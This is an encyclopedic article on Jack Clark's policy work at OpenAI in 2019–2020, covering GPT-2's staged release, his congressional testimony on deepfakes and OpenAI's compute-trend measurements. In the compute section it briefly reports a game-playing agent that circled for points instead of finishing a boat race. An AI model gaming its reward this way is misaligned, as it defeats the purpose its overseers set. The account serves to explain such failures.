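# Jack Clark as OpenAI's policy director, 2019–2020

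## Clark's role at OpenAI and the staged release of GPT-2

Jack Clark is a former technology journalist who became policy director of OpenAI, an AI research company in San Francisco, and later cofounded its competitor Anthropic. In 2019 and 2020, while at OpenAI, he took part in an early public argument over whether a lab should hold back a model that people might misuse. He also testified to Congress about faked media and pressed governments to measure what AI systems can do.

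As a reporter, Clark covered distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for outlets such as The Register and Bloomberg Businessweek. At OpenAI he was strategy and communications director before he became policy director. He also wrote Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, in his spare time. In a February 2019 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (episode 54), he called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He said companies usually sent a lobbyist who knew politics but relied on an engineer back at the office for technical knowledge, so neither side was as well informed as it could have been.

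Two policy colleagues, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell, joined him in that interview. A third, Irene Solaiman, was first author on OpenAI's main report about the language model GPT-2. The group wrote much of its work jointly, and OpenAI published some of it under its name alone, so Clark's own views are clearest in his interviews and newsletter.

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The estimates depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Those pages happened to include translations, summaries and answered questions, and GPT-2 developed a rudimentary ability to do each task without being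 trained specifically for it.

### The February 2019 decision

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, a blog post signed by Clark and six others. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a coherent news article of nine paragraphs. But even on subjects common in its training data, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

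OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. The signatories feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. All of this was already possible, but OpenAI worried about the falling cost of doing it. Brundage stressed in 80,000 Hours that the model wrote faster than any human could and that anyone with a trained system could easily copy it.

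A year earlier, OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, a statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. In the GPT-2 post, OpenAI said that this change might be starting. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Its larger aim was to get AI researchers talking about publication norms, the shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom, when others could misuse the work. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had debated such norms for years. Brundage said on the podcast that other labs had withheld results before, but that OpenAI was publicly giving misuse as its reason.

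The February post contained no timetable for releasing anything larger. OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

### Staged release and private partners

The timetable began to emerge in May, when OpenAI updated the post and introduced the term "staged release" for publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, with time in between to watch for misuse. By November it had released four sizes of GPT-2.

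| Month (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (announced as 117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (announced as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a baseline analysis of detection |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a detector, notes on the model's known biases |

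Each public version was a partial test of the next, because misuse of a weak model would be a warning about a stronger one. OpenAI also weighed other factors before the May release, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others would build their own, and how much demand there was for harmless uses.

OpenAI gave outside researchers private access to the larger models because it could not learn what those models would do from public release alone. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon examined bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's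 output after someone had fine-tuned the model by training it further on text of their choice.

In August, OpenAI announced that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It did not specify what findings or how much misuse would do so. The accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, argued for staged release and for the partnerships.

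### What the evidence showed

The most prominent result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, who described their experiment in a Foreign Affairs article that also appeared in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, generated 20 continuations, and chose the three most convincing. About 500 people then read the two original paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the Times story.

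Seventy-two percent of readers found the most successful synthetic text credible, compared with 83 percent for the real article and 58 percent for the least successful synthetic text. The work later became an academic paper, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, by Kreps, McCain and Brundage, the last of whom worked at OpenAI. According to the paper's 2020 appendix, the respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 125 people assigned to each text in July 2019. The appendix also reprints the texts, and one of the three winning texts includes a quote from the chairman of a nonexistent congressional committee.

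These figures measure a person and a model working together. A person discarded 17 of the 20 texts, and every reader began with two paragraphs of real Times reporting. Kreps and McCain chose this set-up because they expected a propagandist to write the opening and discard the nonsense. The set-up tests that scenario fairly, but it doesn't show how convincing GPT-2 would be without an editor, which is what matters most for automated spam.

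OpenAI drew different lessons from the Cornell work in August and November. In August, the 72 percent figure made it "more cautious" about releasing language models. In November, it reported average credibility scores, out of 10, of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. That reasoning is sound for a single step, since the 774-million model was already public. But a developer that releases models in a series of small steps can end up releasing one so persuasive that it would have hesitated to release it all at once.

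Detecting generated text was the weakest part of the defence against misuse of GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI put the accuracy of existing detectors in the low to mid 90s and thought a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Its own detector, released in November, caught about 95 percent of the full model's output.

The gap is larger than it looks because most text online is real. If 1 percent of a website's 1,000,000 posts are synthetic, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on each kind catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes. It also wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 real posts, so about five in six flagged posts are real. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the false alarms fall to 990, and at 99.99 percent to 99. OpenAI concluded that detectors needed help from human judgement and from metadata, meaning information about a post other than its words. It also acknowledged that publishing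 its detector would help people trying to evade it.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for all four, showing that misuse was possible. OpenAI monitored online forums and found little sign that it was happening. People discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company found no code, instructions or actual cases. It conceded that it could not see every threat. Nine months of monitoring public forums would probably miss a capable group that kept quiet.

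### Objections and replies

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the February decision from the start, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. Critics often complained that OpenAI was stirring up hype. It had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while other scientists could not examine it, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

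Clark had more or less anticipated the complaint that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. On the day of the release, he told 80,000 Hours that GPT-2 was like a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the lawn. Most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, he said, but "that's sort of what we did here". Journalists felt that the risks of AI got too little coverage, and Clark's hypothesis was that a developer willing to talk about them might start a better discussion. Askell defended OpenAI as honest, because people who disagreed could at least see its reasons. Neither answer settles the complaint, since Clark agreed that OpenAI had deliberately led with the danger and critics thought that danger was exaggerated.

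In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the legal scholar Crootof (2019) addressed the suspicion that a company could cite safety to hide something for commercial reasons. She proposed that labs disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can ridicule a bad excuse. She thought OpenAI had shown one way to do this. She was not a detached observer, since she had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February post.

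Researchers also objected that they could not check OpenAI's results without the training code and data. OpenAI's partnerships partly addressed this, but only for the groups it had agreed to work with. Opinion in the field was less hostile to caution than the February reaction suggests. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and they reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these researchers, 59 percent supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. While 84 percent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. OpenAI had published the description of its methods and held back the model. But only 17 percent of the people contacted took part,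 and the questions were about research in general, so the results do not directly measure opinion on GPT-2.

Other critics thought the case for danger was weak. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter that asked for the full model and pointed out that society had survived Photoshop. It also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The critics had the stronger case when OpenAI made its decision. The Cornell study came five months later and provided evidence about what readers believe, but not about whether anyone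 would bother to run such a campaign.

OpenAI had said in February that others could rebuild GPT-2 and that it was only trying to gain time. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also rebuilt the model that month.

Connor Leahy, a student, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July, in defiance of OpenAI. Clark and two of the model's developers, Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, talked with him for an hour. Leahy wrote afterwards that they had been respectful and that Clark had told him useful things about the model's dangers and about how governments and intelligence agencies work, but that he still meant to publish. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine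 Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him not to. He came to think that someone would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should get used to respecting each other's caution before then. His copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so keeping it private set an example but protected nobody directly.

Other developers also held back. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot. Crootof wrote that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2, partly because of OpenAI's argument. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI published the full version, saying it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

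OpenAI tried to turn the example of GPT-2 into a general rule through the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. The two organizations held a dinner on publication norms in March 2019, and the Partnership published a summary. In June they began a research collaboration that became the project "Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning". It was meant to produce questions for scientists to consider before publishing, and frameworks for deciding. CSET judged that researchers had agreed on no firm norms by the end of the year. Crootof had raised the question of whether the research team or somebody outside it should weigh the risks, which the GPT-2 release did not settle. OpenAI weighed the risks of GPT-2 itself, and for the successor, GPT-3, it sold access instead of offering downloads.

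### Two later judgements

Clark returned to the episode in June 2024, when he was head of policy at Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all the misuses OpenAI listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that so far they had mattered less than he expected. Nobody had listed the most disruptive use of language models, which was churning out low-grade text to make money. He thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do, because few organisations have that much skill and money, and misuse spread only when the tools became simple enough for everybody else.

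Clark also conceded some of the critics' points about evidence, agreeing that OpenAI had done too few experiments and had never tested its warning that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others. He went further than most critics on copying. After doubling a public estimate to be safe, he guessed that GPT-2 had cost $100,000 to train, and that the same job in 2024 would cost at most $500. He argued that nobody can control a technology that gets so cheap so quickly.

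Clark also suspected that the slow release had backfired, because fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had just published it. Leahy's first announcement fits this view. GROVER, which Clark gives as an example, fits it less well, because its makers followed OpenAI in keeping their largest versions private. OpenAI may have provoked some imitators and restrained others, and there is no way to know which effect was larger.

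The experience left him wary of policies based on a single confident forecast. He opposed licensing AI developers and doubted that governments would ever give up powers they had acquired, but he accepted that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. He still supported the February post's request that governments measure AI's capabilities and its effects on society.

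Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, defended the staged release of GPT-2 in March 2025. The company had just published an account of its safety thinking that described GPT-2 as a product of an outdated view, in which human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump, so developers should practise by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now favoured "iterative deployment", or releasing systems and learning from how people use them. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reported Brundage's reply that the GPT-2 release had followed exactly this approach, with lessons shared at every step, and that none of it had rested on the idea of a sudden jump. He worried that the new account put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, requiring overwhelming evidence of imminent danger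 before a company would wait.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Clark's account. The February post discusses spam, fake news and impersonation, and does not mention a sudden leap to human-level AI. On the day it came out, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". Clark's account simplifies the record in one respect, since OpenAI did not announce the plan to release GPT-2 in stages until May, three months after it had decided to hold the model back.

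## The June 2019 congressional hearing on deepfakes

On 13 June 2019, four months after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, Clark testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. He spoke about synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that software has generated or altered. Senators had first considered bills on deepfakes in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*.

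Three weeks before the hearing, Facebook had refused to remove a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seemed to slur her words. It was real footage slowed down without any AI. The chairman, Adam Schiff, said in his opening statement, printed in the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), that the video had drawn millions of views in 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. In the days before the hearing, a fake video of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spread on Instagram, according to PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019). Two artists had made it with help from AI companies, and Facebook left it up too.

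Schiff wanted social media companies to adopt policies before the 2020 election. He imagined a foreign state releasing a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. He also raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage that convincing fakes give to people who want to dismiss a real recording as fake.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron, who had coined that phrase with Bobby Chesney, was one of the three other witnesses. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had managed MediFor, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to detect manipulated images and video. Clint Watts studied online influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Clark was the only witness from a company that built AI models.

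### Clark's written argument

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) begins with what Clark called an uncomfortable truth: the problem of deepfakes would get worse, few technical fixes would work alone, and people would have to distrust digital media unless a trustworthy source vouched for it.

He based this on how the technology works. Most faking applies a pattern from one set of data to another, for example to make one person's speech sound like someone else's. Software that speaks translations aloud works in a similar way, and researchers use related techniques to analyse health data and design bridges. A rule against the technique would therefore restrict much useful work.

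The tools were also cheap and easy to find. While preparing the testimony, Clark found free code online for training deepfake systems in a web browser, and more on the code-sharing site GitHub. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to run them. AI researchers usually publish their code because this speeds up science. Clark expected the tools to spread as audio and photo editing had, getting cheaper and simpler until more bad actors could use them.

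Clark concluded that the best place to intervene was often outside the AI system. For instance, a government could help protect people from phone scams that use synthetic voices by making it harder to fake a phone number. The Register took the headline *AI is not the cause, it's an accelerant* from his shorter version of this point at the hearing. The Pelosi video, which fooled people without using AI, supports his view.

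Clark advised people to distrust digital media by default, but widespread distrust also helps liars. In a footnote, he cites Gabon, where suspicion of a government video was linked to an attempted coup. His advice only works if people can reliably recognise real footage, which several of his proposals were meant to help them do.

### His proposals

Clark divided the remedies into technical, institutional and political ones. On the technical side, he doubted that detectors would be enough, because developers can train a generator against a detector until the detector misses its fakes. He wanted research into whether detectors could stay ahead of generators in the long run. In the meantime, platforms could combine detectors with other evidence, such as signs that the account posting a video is a bot, so that a forger would have to fool two different systems. He asked for steady public funding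 for this work, through DARPA or the National Science Foundation.

The institutional proposals were mostly for social media companies. Under a scheme Clark called "Verified Human", a platform would confirm that a photo or video came straight from a phone's sensors and that nobody had altered it before posting. If the platform couldn't tell where something came from, it would attach a visible label saying so, and perhaps a warning if its detectors classified the item as fake. Clark admitted that such warnings could help forgers learn how to beat the detectors. Under "Verified Image", editing software would log changes so that a viewer could see whether someone other than the creator had altered a video. Platforms and news organisations would also share detectors and generators privately. In his spoken statement, Clark compared this to how companies already exchange information about cyberattacks.

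Clark mainly wanted government to help measure the technology. Researchers had no standard tests, so nobody could say how good systems were at producing synthetic media or how well detectors caught it. He proposed that government bring academics and companies together to develop such tests, and hire permanent staff to track AI progress in areas that mattered for national security. He also wanted public education, and pointed to *Elements of AI*, a free Finnish online course for people without technical training. He suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually be needed, but thought governments first had to understand what they were responding to.

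Clark had also asked the AI community for suggestions and received 25 responses from people in industry, academia, journalism and other professions. Common themes were that governments should not regulate basic AI research, and that authentication and watermarks for the output of generative tools needed investment. These views were close to his own, but 25 self-selected respondents are too few to represent the field.

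### Questions from the committee

Clark returned most often to the idea of measurement. When Representative Brad Wenstrup asked about labelling and slowing down suspicious posts, Clark answered that people building new technology rarely foresee its indirect effects, so a third party should track its progress. Later, Representative Val Demings asked how intelligence agencies should forecast the effects of deepfakes. Watts recommended watching the groups likely to use them and the private companies developing the tools. Clark added that researchers published the basic techniques openly, so it would be easy to compile figures on how fast they were improving.

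Both kinds of monitoring would be useful. Research papers show what is technically possible, often before it is common, but not what a troll farm has bought. Less than two weeks later, Clark argued for measurement before the House Science Committee.

Platform liability was more contentious. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. Citron proposed that platforms keep this immunity only if they had reasonable moderation practices. A court would look at a company's general approach, so the company would not lose the protection over one bad decision about a video.

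Representative Peter Welch asked the witnesses whether the law should treat platforms as publishers. Citron said this would go further than she wanted, since publishers would be strictly liable for defamation. Clark was sceptical of controlling speech through platforms at all. He called it a "whack-a-mole issue", because people quickly build new platforms to evade the rules on old ones. He preferred authenticating users and holding them responsible for certain kinds of content. When Welch asked who would be liable for a fake video that ruined a company's stock market launch, Clark deferred to Citron, who said it would be the creator.

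Clark's objection applies better to small sites whose users are determined to avoid moderation than to Facebook, where the Pelosi video spread to people who had not looked for it and would probably not have followed it to an obscure forum. His alternative also has a gap because, as Schiff had already pointed out, it is hard to identify the maker of a fake or to bring someone on the other side of the world to court.

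Welch also asked whether any standard for moderation could avoid seeming to favour one party. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, had complained that companies mostly banned conservatives. Clark suggested open technical standards for judging whether something was fake. Academics would do most of the development, companies would contribute, and independent scientists would audit the result.

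Such standards could make the factual judgement more credible, but people would still have to make the harder decision. Doermann had told the House Intelligence Committee that practically everything online has been changed in some way, if only by cropping or a colour adjustment, so software can list the changes but a person has to decide whether they matter. Even a video known to be fake may deserve to stay up. Clark and Citron both thought Facebook was right to leave up the Zuckerberg video, which Citron considered satire. Representative Jim Himes was alarmed by her view that platforms should have removed the Pelosi video, and asked what would happen if a humour magazine had made it.

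Clark, a former journalist, was also pessimistic about correcting fakes after they had spread. He guessed that only a tiny minority of those who saw the Pelosi video would ever learn it was doctored. Fact-checking was expensive, he said, and fewer and fewer news organisations could afford it. These problems are a good argument for attaching information about a video's origin before people share it, as Clark and Doermann both wanted.

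### Free tools and a withheld model

Representative Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source. Doermann said yes, because adversaries would get hold of them anyway and because people needed tools to judge what they saw. His main example was MediFor, which detected fakes rather than created them, so he was partly answering a different question. Clark did not answer, although OpenAI was withholding a model at the time.

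In his written testimony, Clark said that the spread of AI tools is very difficult to control and that OpenAI was right to be cautious with GPT-2. These claims are hard to reconcile, though less so if one distinguishes old tools from new ones. Face-swapping software was already public, and no company could recall it. OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 only privately, with research partners, and could still choose when to publish them. Clark also blamed the spread of AI tools partly on researchers' habit of publishing everything, which staged release was an attempt to change.

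But this defence justifies only a delay, and the delay was short, since other groups had rebuilt GPT-2 by August. Clark acknowledged in his testimony that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the model's scientific value. This was also a reason for the public measurement he requested, since without it each company would have to guess.

### Political deepfakes and the law by 2026

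Clark was right that synthetic media would get cheaper and more common, though American campaigns were slow to pay for it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that by 11 October 2026 the project had found more than $137 million spent on 220 midterm election videos made at least partly with AI. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

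Some ads in the count used AI only for minor purposes, such as replacing stock footage of a handshake, and were not deepfakes. Others were close to what Schiff had feared. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a speech that the real Talarico never gave.

At the hearing, Schiff worried most about foreign governments. Watts warned that the greater threat might come from inside the country, including from political groups, and Citron urged candidates to promise not to use deepfakes. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Republican advertisers paid for 81 percent of the AI-generated ads in 2026 and Democrats for 12 percent. It also cites a survey in which 95 percent of likely voters called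 it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

Spending shows that campaigns adopted the technology, but not that it changed votes. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, warned Rogelberg that voters might stop believing anything, which is when the liar's dividend is greatest. He had not measured whether this was happening.

Clark's idea of recording where media comes from also gained support. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity to write a technical standard for recording a file's origin and edits. But these records could not be relied on to identify AI-generated ads in 2026. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers found such ads by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and examining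 the images, and they were sure they had missed some. Only 27 percent of the ads in the October count had a disclaimer. A university project funded by foundations produced the count, although Clark had wanted government to do the measuring.

Congress has since legislated on sexual deepfakes, the harm that Citron had stressed. She had described how a fake sex video drove the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub offline for months, and said that under American law the person who first posted such a video would probably escape prosecution. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and had until 19 May 2026 to comply. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces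 this rule (FTC, 2026).

Federal law still did not regulate AI in political ads in late October 2026, Dale Leal noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). But MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states that have passed laws on political deepfakes since 2019. According to Ballotpedia, most of the laws in force in January 2026 exempted material that disclosed the fakery. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, but courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, as reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

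## Measuring AI: compute trends and the OECD expert groups

Clark had been asking Congress to measure AI for more than a year before the deepfakes hearing. In April 2018, he gave a House subcommittee three priorities: ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. A month later, OpenAI published a measurement that he used in his next appearances.

### What "AI and Compute" counted

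On 16 May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, a blog post by two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who thanked Clark for his help. They estimated the compute, or amount of calculation, that developers had used to train well-known AI systems. They reasoned that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute, and that compute is the easiest of the three to measure. They looked at the compute used to train a single model because they thought it was a better indicator of the power of the best models than chip speed or data-centre capacity.

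They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 10^20 operations, counting each addition or multiplication as one operation.

Amodei and Hernandez had two ways of estimating the total computation in a training run, and applied both to AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The first was to count operations. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million images and went through the set 90 times. Processing an image once took about 0.75 billion steps, each a multiplication and an addition. They doubled that figure to count the two separately, then tripled the result to include adjusting the model's parameters. This gave a total of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

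The second method used the hardware's speed and the training time. AlexNet's developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely run at full speed, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these had run at a third of it. That gave 0.0058, very close to the first answer. They used the first method for most systems and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

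The compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in October 2017. The total increase was 300,000-fold. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, and important work could use far less. In an appendix, OpenAI estimated that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. That is about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

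OpenAI later added data going back to 1959. MIT Technology Review covered the addendum on 11 November 2019 in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster...* Clark was an author of the addendum this time, with Girish Sastry, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to the reference list in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020).

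The four found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The field's booms and busts had hardly affected this rate. Many older papers left out hardware details, so they aimed only to estimate those papers' compute to within a factor of ten. They concluded that policymakers should consider more funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming very expensive.

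### The case for a weather service

On 26 June 2019 Clark cited the 300,000-fold figure in written testimony for a House Science Committee hearing on the social and ethical implications of AI. He concluded from it that AI might progress faster than people expected, because they are bad at picturing what such an increase means. He also concluded that the weaknesses of AI systems might grow along with the compute, unless developers found smarter algorithms and society found better ways to govern the organisations building them.

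He gave examples of such weaknesses. OpenAI had once trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled in a lagoon, on fire, hitting the same high-scoring targets instead of finishing the race. This shows that a system can follow its instructions and still defeat their purpose. Clark had no data, however, on whether larger systems failed more badly. His first conclusion also required a measure of how much progress each increase in compute had produced, which the compute figures could not provide.

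For comparison, Clark told the committee that Moore's law would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period. The figure in OpenAI's updated post is sevenfold. The figures differ because Clark assumed that computers double in capability every 18 months, while the post uses a doubling time of two years. Over five and a half years, the first rate gives about 12.7-fold growth and the second about 6.7-fold.

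Clark wanted Congress to provide "the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI. He wanted the government to regularly test AI products for failures such as bias, perhaps through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. He also wanted federal agencies to disclose more about the AI they bought, and Congress to give more money to NIST and academic researchers.

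Clark sat on the steering committee of the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress, and had spent more than two years trying to find out where people were using AI. He found the data "piecemeal and partial" because companies had little reason to describe their systems, and he often had to rely on vendors' press releases, news reports and leaks. When Representative Mikie Sherrill asked the witnesses how AI would affect jobs, Clark replied that none of them could give her a number, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

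Representative Don Beyer repeated the compute figure, along with the 12-fold comparison, and asked what would happen when AI ran the rest of people's lives. Clark answered that Congress should build institutions for measuring AI now, so that they would be ready when systems became much more powerful. Beyer had called the figure an increase in "machine-learning power", but OpenAI had counted only the compute used for training. Others made the same mistake. When the AI Index repeated the 3.4-month doubling in its 2019 report, one blogger reported it under the title *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates* (2019).

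The index covered the whole field, but this number came from one company. This also illustrates a problem Clark had raised at the hearing, that the available data came from industry, "which has its own biases". Two of the other witnesses went further. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute wanted the law to make companies waive trade secrecy when it prevented outsiders from holding them to account. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had tested an Amazon face analysis product and found it made no errors on white men but got 31 percent of women of color wrong. She said an Amazon vice president then made false statements to discredit her work, and she asked Congress to fund research free of conflicts of interest.

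Their point matters for Clark's proposal because a government agency can buy an AI product and test it, but it cannot count the compute behind a model unless the developer publishes the details or is required to disclose them. Amodei and Hernandez had depended on published papers and on researchers willing to confirm their estimates. Clark's plan relied mostly on persuading companies, academics and officials to work together. In a footnote, he explained that he could speak bluntly because OpenAI had no commercial products for regulators to restrict, though a year later it was selling access to GPT-3.

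In April 2020, Clark and many others, led by his colleague Miles Brundage, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. Three of its recommendations concerned computing hardware. The report recommended that at least one lab measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. It also recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, and that governments pay for more computing power for academics so that they could verify companies' claims. This was a new reason for funding that Clark had already requested to help academics keep up with industry.

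### How the trend held up

The trend had probably ended by the time Clark and his co-authors wrote the addendum. They described an era of rapid growth from 2012 "to now", but all the data they added were from before 2012. The newest systems on their chart were still AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero.

GPT-3 used far less compute than the trend predicted. Multiplying AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days by 300,000 gives about 1,740 for AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have reached about 970,000 by May 2020, 31 months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported 3,640 for GPT-3, based on a count of operations like the one OpenAI made for AlexNet: 175 billion parameters, times 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), times six operations. GPT-3 used about twice as much compute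 as AlphaGo Zero, but less than 1/250 of what the trend predicted. Errors of a factor of two or three cannot explain a gap that large.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues offered an explanation for why Amodei and Hernandez's trend line, fitted to only 15 systems, was too steep. With 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues saw two separate trends. Most models followed one, but from late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, large companies also trained a few models that used about 100 times more compute than the rest. A single line from the ordinary models of 2012 to the much larger ones of 2017 would therefore be too steep. Sevilla and colleagues were not sure of the division, which they had first made by intuition and then justified statistically.

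The research group Epoch AI later updated this work with three times as many estimates. It found that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. OpenAI's trend was more than elevenfold a year.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's addendum | 1959–2012 | About 2 years |
| OpenAI's original post | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most models | 2010–2022 | About 6 months |
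| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2015–2022 | About 10 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months |

Epoch AI's growth rate has passed the kind of test that OpenAI's failed. At fourfold growth a year from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, used twice that. But researchers made this check afterwards, when they already knew the answer. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had to choose between growth rates of about threefold and sevenfold a year.

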